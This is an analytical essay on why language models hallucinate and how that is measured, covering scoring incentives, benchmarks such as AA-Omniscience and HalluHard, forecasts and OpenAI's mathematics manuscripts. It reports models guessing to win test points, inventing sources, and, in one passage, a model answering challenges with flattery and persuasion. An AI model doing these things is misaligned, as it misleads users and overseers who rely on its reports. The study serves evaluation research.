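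To show that hallucination is avoidable, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that contains a calculator and a list of questions with their answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program doesn't hallucinate, but few people would find it useful. It is harder to build a model that abstains on the right questions and stays useful on the rest. Kalai and colleagues report that Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) proved, for broad classes of languages, that a model which generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

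Adding more "I don't know" replies to the pretraining text would not be enough to stop models from making up answers. If half of all questions about obscure people in that text are answered "I don't know", a calibrated model will abstain half the time. The other half of the time, it will still make up an answer, such as a date, if the correct one was not in its training data.

### Proofs that cover every computable model

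Some theorists claim that hallucination is unavoidable for all models, calibrated or not. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli made this claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). Mohsin and colleagues, who cite them, give a proof by diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

One can number all the models in some class 0, 1, 2 and so on, and number all possible questions the same way. If model 0 replies "yes" to question 0, the right answer is defined as "no", and if it replies anything else, the right answer is "yes". The same rule applies to model 1 on question 1, and so on down the list. Every model in the class then gets at least one question wrong, no matter how large it is or how long its developers trained it.

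The proof is valid, but it shows only that for any list of models there is a set of right answers, constructed from the models' own replies, on which they all fail. It does not show that they fail on actual facts, such as the capitals of countries, which a finite table can hold without error. The proof also counts abstaining as a failure. If model 0 replies "I don't know", the proof sets the right answer to "yes", which makes the model wrong although it has stated nothing false.

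The proof also doesn't show how often models err, because it needs only one wrong answer per model. Mohsin and colleagues claim a stronger result, that each model is wrong on infinitely many questions, but their printed proof doesn't establish it. It matches question *k* with model number *k* mod (*k* + 1), the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so each model still gets only one question designed to make it fail. Taking the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on easily repairs the proof, because each model then comes up infinitely often. But infinitely many errors can still be very rare. A calculator that failed only on powers of ten would fail infinitely often, but on only ten of the first billion positive whole numbers.

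Mohsin and colleagues' result on the halting problem is about a real question, whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer it correctly in every case. If a language model got only finitely many cases wrong, a programmer could correct those with a list, and the corrected program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So any model that replies "yes" or "no" to every case must be wrong infinitely often. But the theorem allows only those two replies. Mohsin and colleagues accept that a model could refuse to answer, and say that this would reveal incompleteness. A model can be incomplete without saying anything false, so the result does not show that it must hallucinate. They also prove that a model of limited size cannot store unlimited arbitrary facts, but a model could likewise refuse to answer when it lacks a fact.

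### Why guessing pays

Models could therefore abstain, but they often do not, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that replies "I don't know" has none. Over 3,650 such questions, the guessing model gains about ten points and makes about 3,640 false statements. Under this rule, abstaining is never the best reply, however unsure the model is, because some answer always has a chance of being right.

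Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests that are influential or appear on widely followed leaderboards, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real users, gives some. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 points out of 10 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

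Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent wrongly, and declined the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made more than three times as many errors. When told that only correct answers would count and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8 percent and o4-mini 20.2 percent. o4-mini's earlier lead in accuracy therefore seems to have come from guessing more often.

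### A penalty for wrong answers

Some school and university entrance exams deduct points for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues propose the same for language models. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer cost *L* points. A model that is right with probability *c* can expect

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *L*

points if it answers. This is above zero when *c* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). If the test maker wants models to answer only when their confidence is above some threshold *t*, she sets *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solves for the penalty:

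*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

For a threshold of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5/0.5, or 1 point. For 0.75 it is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, and for 0.9 it is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) The expected scores for answering at different levels of confidence are as follows.

| Threshold | Penalty | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
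| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80 percent confident should answer under the first two rules and abstain under the third. Test makers can get the same effect without penalizing wrong answers by giving *t* points for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 75 percent confident.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing errors is an old idea. They propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, and doing so on the main tests instead of adding special tests for hallucination. A model that is told the penalty doesn't have to infer how cautious the test maker wants it to be, so it can guess freely on a quiz and hold back where errors are heavily penalized.

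Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. Under the usual scoring, this check lowered the accuracy of all four models, for instance from 49 to 42 percent for GPT-5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised all four scores, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

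The check also raised accuracy slightly when the question stated that there was no penalty. This gain is less impressive because Kalai and colleagues changed the method for that case, so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

Stating the penalty improved scores even without the check. Under a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did, and the other three models also improved. Marcus's complaint about telling models not to hallucinate is therefore too simple, since a precise instruction changed how often these models answered. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, they still answered too often without the check. All four scored below zero, so they would have done better to reply "I don't know" to every question. A scoring rule works only if the model can tell roughly how likely it is to be right and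 uses that estimate to decide whether to answer.

### Objections to the incentive account

Leaderboard scores do not change a model's weights, and Kalai and colleagues concede in OpenAI's summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They argue that developers use these scores to choose data, methods and finished models, and so end up with models that guess. This is plausible, but their experiment shows only that scoring affects which method looks better. A direct test would compare two models that developers trained alike except for the scoring rule, which the experiment does not do.

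GPT-5-mini is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim. OpenAI released it although it declined 63 percent of the questions and lost accuracy by doing so. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* had earlier reported that o1-mini and o1-preview, models from 2024, declined questions more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Developers can evidently resist the incentive, so it is better seen as a pressure than as a full explanation.

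The incentive to guess may be stronger in post-training than on leaderboards. If developers reward a verified answer with 1 and everything else with 0, a guess can earn the reward but "I don't know" cannot, so training directly adjusts the model's weights to favour guessing. People who rank answers may also prefer a confident reply to an honest "I don't know". New rules for public tests would not correct either problem unless developers also changed their training rewards.

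Another difficulty is that some false answers do not come from missing knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists except for one fact, which was true of only one of them, and asked which scientist it described. They also asked about the relevant facts separately. The error rate ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent when the models had to give only a name, over 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. Many errors occurred even where the model had answered the separate questions correctly.

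In a second test, Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Their motivating example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, but the car has to be there to be washed. Gemini got 18 of the 500 wrong, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182.

Hu and colleagues argue that models make these errors because associations that are very common in the training text, such as the one between short distances and walking, outweigh the detail that matters. Their supporting theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt does not help the model choose between the two candidates, which is much of what they want to explain. The test results do not depend on the theorem, and they fit the reduction well enough, since Kalai and colleagues also allow for errors from poor models and unfamiliar questions.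 The results are more of a problem for the proposed remedy, because a penalty that deters a model from guessing when it is unsure will not stop it from giving a wrong answer it is confident in. It is unclear how confident the models were, because both tests made them choose between two options without letting them abstain.

Kalai and colleagues also admit that their scoring is simplistic. It treats a slightly wrong date the same as dangerous advice, and it has no category for hedged replies such as "probably in autumn". Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so good behaviour under an open rubric may not carry over to ordinary use. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, since a model that finds nothing useful still gains by guessing.

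### Changes in scoring

Some evaluations now penalise wrong answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in 2026, uses a "net score" that gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues consider this arguably better than plain accuracy and suggest stating the scoring rule in the prompt.

OpenAI designed SimpleQA to count wrong answers separately from questions a model did not attempt, but developers often quote only its accuracy score. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's 2025 announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. Their survey of ten tests is from June 2025, so it can't show how many of the tests have changed their rules since.

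OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but do not specify how much worse a wrong answer is. The net score applies the same penalty to a wrong answer on every question. With a penalty of 1, a model that is 60 percent sure of a lift's weight limit still scores higher on average by stating it than by not answering.

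## The argument that the faults are shrinking and can be checked

Optimists argue that language models make fewer mistakes with each generation, and that software or people can catch many of those that remain. Much of their evidence that mistakes are becoming rarer comes from Marcus's own test questions.

### The failure lists

In January 2020 Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had completed badly. In one prompt, someone put two trophies on a table and added another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. In another, it gave Creole as the fluent language of a person who grew up on the Greek island of Mykonos. After GPT-3 came out later that year, Marcus and Ernest Davis published a second list. One of the prompts described someone absent-mindedly pouring a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinking it, and GPT-3 continued,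 "You are now dead."

In June 2022, Scott Alexander's *My Bet* tested a newer version of GPT-3 on nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander scored it between five and seven out of nine, depending on how strict one is, and 4.5 out of six. The model now answered that there were three trophies and that the person from Mykonos spoke Greek. Alexander used Marcus's exact wording, but he also tried a similar question each time, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples to the training data. He blamed some of the remaining failures on the prompts. For example, the model continued a story about keys left in a pub by putting them in a purse, but it answered correctly when he asked directly where the keys were. He wrote that each of Marcus's examples gets corrected within a year or two.

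Marcus replied that some of the examples had improved but the general problems had not. He thought the models still had no world model, so anyone could find new failures of the same kind. Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only the questions that older models got wrong, so he could not have noticed if newer models did worse on the others. When Davis ran the full second list, he found a smaller improvement and some backsliding.

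This flaw matters because the software chooses tokens at random. A model with an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right will fail about 50 of them. If it is retested on those 50, it will get about 25 right, even though the model hasn't changed. Some of the improvement Alexander found may have come from this effect.

Marcus and Davis's method has the opposite weakness, because it would probably find failures even in a model that rarely fails. They had no access to GPT-3 themselves, so they used someone else's to run about 150 examples, looking for failures. If a later model failed only one question in 100, 150 attempts would still have a 78 percent chance of producing at least one failure. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many errors in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be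 made statistically negligible*, Suzuki defends the mathematical version of this point, that errors can be unavoidable and still almost never happen.

A better test would use questions written before the model came out, kept private, and not chosen because an earlier model had failed them. If the failure rate on each new set fell to that of ordinary adults, this would count heavily against Marcus, while levelling off well above that rate would count against Alexander. Alexander made a similar commitment in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, giving a 66 percent chance that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and might for instance beat a ten-year-old. Hu and colleagues' everyday problems, such as the one about the car wash, are only a rough measure of progress towards this, because they were designed to mislead and no children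 took the test for comparison.

By August 2025 Marcus himself was finding some failures harder to produce. In *GPT-5*, Marcus (2025) wrote that the new model got several of his first questions right and failed completely only when he tried images, though other people showed that it still broke the rules of chess. The psychologist Steven Pinker, with whom Marcus had worked on his dissertation, conceded more. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Pinker admitted that large networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do, but denied that this put them on a path to omniscience.

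### Errors that software can catch

A model that is usually wrong can still be useful if wrong answers are cheap to detect. Suppose each answer costs 1 dollar to produce and one in ten is right. If a program can check each answer for 10 cents, a verified correct answer costs 11 dollars on average. If an expert has to check each answer for 200 dollars, a verified correct answer from the same model costs 2,010 dollars on average.

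Programmers check a model's code by running tests on it, although tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. Mathematicians have a stricter check in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems that had been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean versions of all ten proofs contained no "sorry", the word that Lean users write in place of a missing step.

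OpenAI then released far more than it had checked. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, produced by giving about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the first manuscripts in less than 24 hours. A sign error had invalidated one argument and affected two related papers. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 others.

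Three of the 722 papers, or 0.4 percent, were withdrawn, but that counts only fatal errors found within a day, and the true share of papers with such errors may be higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the papers to be correct or repairable. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he worries about the more than half that Lean has not checked.

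Lean verifies the statement written in its own code, so even after a Lean check someone has to confirm that this is the statement in the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge examined OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, they found that the Lean code and the written paper do not match. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out.

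Where a formal check is possible, it can take less time than finding the answer. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. Checking by hand can be harder. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had already acknowledged that research proofs are hard to judge without expert review. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. She also asked ChatGPT, which called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination", but a second model's opinion, though easy to get, does not settle whether a proof is right.

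### Errors that people have to catch

No tool can check a biography, a legal summary or a doctor's notes the way Lean checks a proof. Axios describes a Yale study from May 2026 in which medical notes written by AI often left out important details, such as how long the symptoms had lasted. Rereading the note will not reveal an omission, so the reader has to go back to the patient or a recording. First-year medical students who used the AI drafts to revise their own notes generally maintained the quality of those notes, probably because they already knew the case.

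Checking can also take up the time the tool saved, and people skip it. A March 2026 study of service workers found that people failed to check AI-written content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Asking the model to check itself is a poor substitute. In a Harvard study, when consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged answers they believed to be wrong, the model responded with flattery and other persuasion instead of corrections.

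Fewer errors also make each check less worthwhile. Suppose a check costs 5 dollars of someone's time and an uncaught error costs 100 dollars. When 20 percent of answers are wrong, a check prevents 20 dollars of expected loss. At 2 percent it prevents only 2 dollars, so a sensible user stops checking. This user is still better off, because each answer now costs 2 dollars in expected errors instead of 5 dollars in checking. When an error costs 10,000 dollars, a check still prevents 200 dollars of expected loss, but an employee who has just seen fifty good answers in a row may skip it.

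In *Tech experts are starting to doubt*, O'Brien (2023) quotes Emily Bender's prediction that even improved models would fail mostly in obscure cases, where a reader is less likely to notice. Axios likewise reported in 2026 that convincing errors, rather than obvious ones, are now the main problem.

### The comparison with people

Alexander questioned what Marcus's examples showed by pointing out that people make mistakes too. He put the same fifteen questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right against GPT-3's 63 percent. Those figures match scores of 11 and 9.5, so the one child tested was ahead by one and a half answers. Alexander argued that enough simple pattern-matching becomes a world model, and that children, dreamers and distracted adults have one to a lesser degree. A silly mistake would then show only that a language model has not yet developed a full world model.

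In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answered that human weaknesses are no standard to aim for. People are bad at arithmetic, but nobody could claim to have built a general intelligence just because their machine also gets sums wrong. This is a fair point about what to demand of a machine, but it does not address Alexander's argument about what we can infer from a mistake.

Anyone deciding whether to use a model needs to compare the number and kind of errors it makes with those of the person who would otherwise do the work. A researcher who does not know someone's birthday will usually admit it or look it up, whereas DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's. A flaw in a widely used model also affects all its users at once, not just one researcher's readers.

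### Scoring the forecasts

Several people in the industry predicted when hallucinations would end. In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the problem to be in "a much, much better place" within a year and a half to two years, by which time people would no longer talk about it. People were still discussing it in September 2025, when OpenAI published a paper on why models hallucinate. In September 2023 Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and a Microsoft board member, offered to bet "any sum of money" that hallucinations could fall to the rate of human experts within months. Marcus quoted this in late 2024, alongside a recent conversation in which ChatGPT had invented a scandal about a film critic. No developer had shown that its models met Hoffman's standard, though one conversation cannot establish a rate. Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year*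 (2024) carried a similar forecast from a former Google researcher, and that deadline has also passed. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, was more careful in 2023 and said only that there would always be some rate of error.

Marcus's best-known forecast is the title of his 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. In August 2025 he said that by a wall he meant real progress in some respects and none in others. Almost any mixed record would fit that description. The title suggests a stronger claim, which the later results in mathematics contradict. Developers' growing reliance on post-training suggests that he was closer to right in his narrower claim that making models larger would not be enough.

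In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus listed seventeen high-confidence predictions, and he later counted sixteen as correct. Some were very safe, such as the prediction that hallucinations would "continue to haunt" generative AI, which would be true whether models invented one answer in five or one in five hundred. A riskier one, which he also counts as correct, was that no system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The bet runs to the end of 2027. In October 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Marcus an 85.5 percent chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*, but that was before the advances of 2026.

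His worst predictions have been about money. He wrote, with medium confidence, that the valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall in 2025. He put OpenAI's valuation at 300 to 500 billion dollars that August, and by October 2026 the company reportedly hoped for as much as 1.4 trillion. He had already admitted to being "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024. For 2026, he predicted more work on world models and neurosymbolic systems, but no artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human abilities. He also predicted that he would be less accurate than in 2025, because the field had become more open to new ideas.

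### Who may claim the tools

The longest-running forecasts are about how AGI will be built. In 2022 Alexander gave a 90 percent chance that it would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, and a 66 percent chance that it would do so without a shift to the neurosymbolic systems Marcus wants. Marcus put the chance that symbols would be needed at 80 percent and took Alexander's figure to be 34 percent (100 minus 66). But 10 of those 34 points were for an AGI that does not descend from that kind of deep learning. Alexander therefore gave a 24 percent chance to an AGI that descends from it with neurosymbolic additions.

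Both men could claim victory with such a mixed system, as Marcus acknowledged at the time. Today's models already raise this problem, because they answer many questions by running code or searching the web. In his essay on o3 and Grok 4, Marcus counts the code they run as evidence for neurosymbolic AI. An optimist can reply that calculators were always available, and that the advance is a network that learned when to use one.

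A model's success with tools is evidence against the forecast that products built on language models will stay unreliable, but not against Marcus's claim that a network cannot become reliable by itself. In 2022 he promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a future GPT passed his comprehension challenge, provided it was just a bigger GPT-3 with "no extra bells and whistles". Hardly any current products meet that condition, so almost none would oblige him to make the video by passing.

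Results without tools are more informative. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports that it worked in plain text with no internet, code or mathematical software, and that three former medallists graded its proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, by contrast, is a neurosymbolic hybrid. Marcus called OpenAI's result impressive and asked how the model's design differed from earlier ones, which OpenAI did not disclose. Unless the model has a hidden symbolic component, the result counts against his view that networks need symbols to reason at length. It is little evidence about factual errors, because a model can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning, as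 it can a proof.

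## How often current models state falsehoods, with and without search

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, without web search, have a hallucination rate as low as about 1 percent on the LongFact test, a figure it credits to OpenAI. On the HalluHard test, also without web search, their rates range from 65 to 85 percent. LongFact requires long answers on topics that the web covers thoroughly, while HalluHard uses specialised questions and requires a source for every factual claim.

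How often a model states falsehoods therefore depends on how hard the questions are, whether it is allowed to search the web or decline to answer, and what the testers count as an error.

### Correct answers minus wrong ones

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models from many developers, launched a test called AA-Omniscience in November 2025 to measure what models know without looking anything up. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications and discarded any that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (the answer is 24.8).

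The models receive no documents or search tool. They are told to give only the answer, and to say so if they do not know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For coal coke, "25" is partially correct because it is not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. If a model replies that it is not certain without checking a source, the reply counts as not attempted.

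If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of replies in these four groups, the main score is

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

This is the scoring rule with a penalty of 1 that Kalai and colleagues discuss, multiplied by 100. A model scores 0 if it answers every question and gets half of them right, or if it declines every question. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have come fourth at the launch if added to the 36 models they tested.

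The company also publishes a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

This rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of those it did not answer correctly, so it measures how often a model gives a false answer when it lacks the correct one.

A model's hallucination rate on *AA-Omniscience* can be much higher than the share of all its answers that are false. On 24 April 2026, Artificial Analysis' page for the test listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 57 percent correct and an index of 20. The index is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so GPT-5.5 got about 37 percent of these difficult questions wrong. It declined or only partially answered the other 6 percent. The hallucination rate counts wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model failed to answer correctly, so GPT-5.5's rate was 37 divided by 43, or 86 percent.

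### Why a tiny model had the best rate

On 5 September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results, at 1 percent. As its name indicates, it has about one billion weights, which is very small for a language model. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models generally know more of the answers, so this one probably knows very few.

If a small model gets 60 of the 6,000 questions right and 59 wrong, and declines the other 5,881, its hallucination rate is 59 divided by 5,940, or about 1 percent. Yet it has answered only 119 questions, and about half of those answers are false. Its index is almost exactly 0, which is a better measure of its usefulness.

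The rate can also make a model that answers most questions correctly look worse than it is. Two models might each answer 5 percent of the questions wrongly. If the first answers 90 percent correctly and declines the other 5 percent, its rate is 5 divided by 10, or 50 percent. If the second answers 10 percent correctly and declines the other 85 percent, its rate is 5 divided by 90, or about 6 percent. Both make the same number of false statements, but the first gives nine times as many correct answers.

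The models tested at the launch showed a similar pattern. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 26 percent, but it answered only 16 percent of the questions correctly and about 22 percent incorrectly. Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of 48 percent and the best index, because it got 36 percent of the questions right and about 31 percent wrong. GPT-5 got slightly more right, 39 percent, but had a rate of 81 percent. It got about half of all the questions wrong, which gives an index of about −10.

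### The best scores over one year

| Date | Best index | Most correct answers | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) |
| 24 April 2026 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 17% (Grok 4.20) |
| 5 September 2026 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 1% (MiniCPM5-1B) |
| 1 November 2026 (new questions) | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

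When Artificial Analysis announced its test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. A year later, the leading model gave more than ten right answers for every wrong one.

The last row comes from a new 3,000-question version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published, and it warns against comparing scores directly across the two versions. Most models score lower on the new questions, but Claude Fable 5.1 went from 43 to 46. The company also changed the grading model twice between the launch and September. Such changes can move a score by a few points but are unlikely to explain a rise from 4.8 to 44. Some of that rise could still come from developers preparing their models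 specifically for this test.

Gemini 4 Carbon's lead comes from declining to answer. With an index of 54, its percentage of wrong answers is *c* − 54, where *c* is now its percentage of correct ones. Its hallucination rate was 11 percent, so

(*c* − 54) / (100 − *c*) = 0.11

which makes *c* about 59. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong, and declined or only partially answered the remaining 36 percent. GPT-5.5 had about as many right answers in April, on the older questions, but seven or eight times as many wrong ones.

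This fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that a model can avoid most false answers by abstaining, without knowing any more. It also adds to the evidence against Marcus's claim that telling a model not to hallucinate does not work. Both models were told to admit ignorance. GPT-5.5 mostly failed to do so, whereas Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only about one in nine of the questions it could not answer correctly. It still gave about 140 false answers to 3,000 questions.

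Whether Gemini 4 Carbon is the better model depends on how much errors matter. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 percent right with an index of 46, so it got 22 percent wrong. It gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but made more than four times as many false statements. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version of the index could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. Claude would then score 57 and Gemini 56.

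These percentages don't apply to everyday questions, because the test leaves out questions that leading models find easy. The questions are all in English, and many come from American and British sources. Jackson and colleagues add that questions written by GPT-5 may favour models from the same family, although GPT-5 itself did poorly.

### Developers' own figures

OpenAI's figure of about 1 percent on LongFact may well be accurate, but Fan and colleagues point out that such tests use topics covered extensively on the web. These facts appear many times in a model's training data, so the model should rarely get them wrong.

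Short factual questions also become easy once a model can search. GPT-5 with extended reasoning and web search scored 95.1 percent on SimpleQA, a test that GPT-5-mini and o4-mini struggled with when they had no search tool. About 3 percent of the test's reference answers are probably wrong, so a better model could score only slightly higher.

A Google model leads Google's own factuality test. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* treats this as a conflict of interest, but also credits the researchers with keeping some questions private, documenting their method and accepting models from other companies. Independent researchers would have to repeat the test to settle the matter.

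Testers need harder questions to learn anything about search. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which a web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. For its hardest set, the researchers chose questions that models such as GPT-4.1 almost always get wrong, so those models' low scores on it do not show how often an ordinary search fails.

### Invented sources and unsupported claims

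A model can make a false statement without citing anything, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. It can also cite a book or court decision that does not exist. Or it can cite a real document that does not support its claim, even if the claim is true. This is harder to notice because the link works and the title looks right.

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard (February 2026) to detect bad citations over the course of a conversation. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question concerns a mechanic on trial for assault. The night before the alleged crime, he told a witness he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away, and the question is whether the court may hear this testimony.

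After the first answer, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, based on the conversation. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. The tested model receives the whole conversation each time, including any mistakes it has already made.

To grade the answers, a program picks up to five claims from each and looks for the cited sources, reading the full text where it can, including PDFs. It checks whether each claim's source exists as described and supports what the model wrote. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper it cited is real, but that paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

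HalluHard measures whether a model's sources support its claims, so a false claim would pass both checks if it accurately repeated an error from a real source.

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search. The table gives the percentage of failures.

| | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four subjects | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |
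| Research papers: source missing or misdescribed | 38.6 | 7.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| Research papers: source does not support the claim | 83.9 | 29.5 | 73.8 | 51.6 |

(The GPT-5.2 figures are for the version with extended reasoning.)

Search removed most of the invented sources. It was less effective against unsupported claims, and about half of GPT-5.2's claims about research papers were still unsupported. This is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from their search results, so they could find the right paper and still have to guess at its details. A better search tool might correct much of this without any change to the model. Claude cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT cited more research papers, so part of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read.

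In two cases the rate was higher with search. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 33.5 to 35.6 percent on legal questions, and Opus 4.5's rose from 25.7 to 29.0 percent on programming. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that search helped in either case.

Outside programming, these rates are the percentage of claims that fail. If 30 percent of claims fail and each answer contains five, about 83 percent of answers (1 − 0.7^5) would contain at least one failed claim. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers. For programming, Fan and colleagues counted an answer as a failure if it contained any invented package or function, such as a call to "read_jsonl", which the data library pandas does not have. An average over the four subjects therefore combines percentages of claims with percentages of answers.

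The failure rate tended to rise as a conversation went on. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared in later ones, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. In programming, the failure rate fell instead, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower. For example, a request to correct one function gives a model less opportunity to make things up than an initial request for a whole program.

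The grading program also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims by hand. The program agreed with them 97 percent of the time on whether a source existed, but only 88 percent of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other on the second question 92.5 percent of the time. The rates for unsupported claims could therefore be off by several percentage points.

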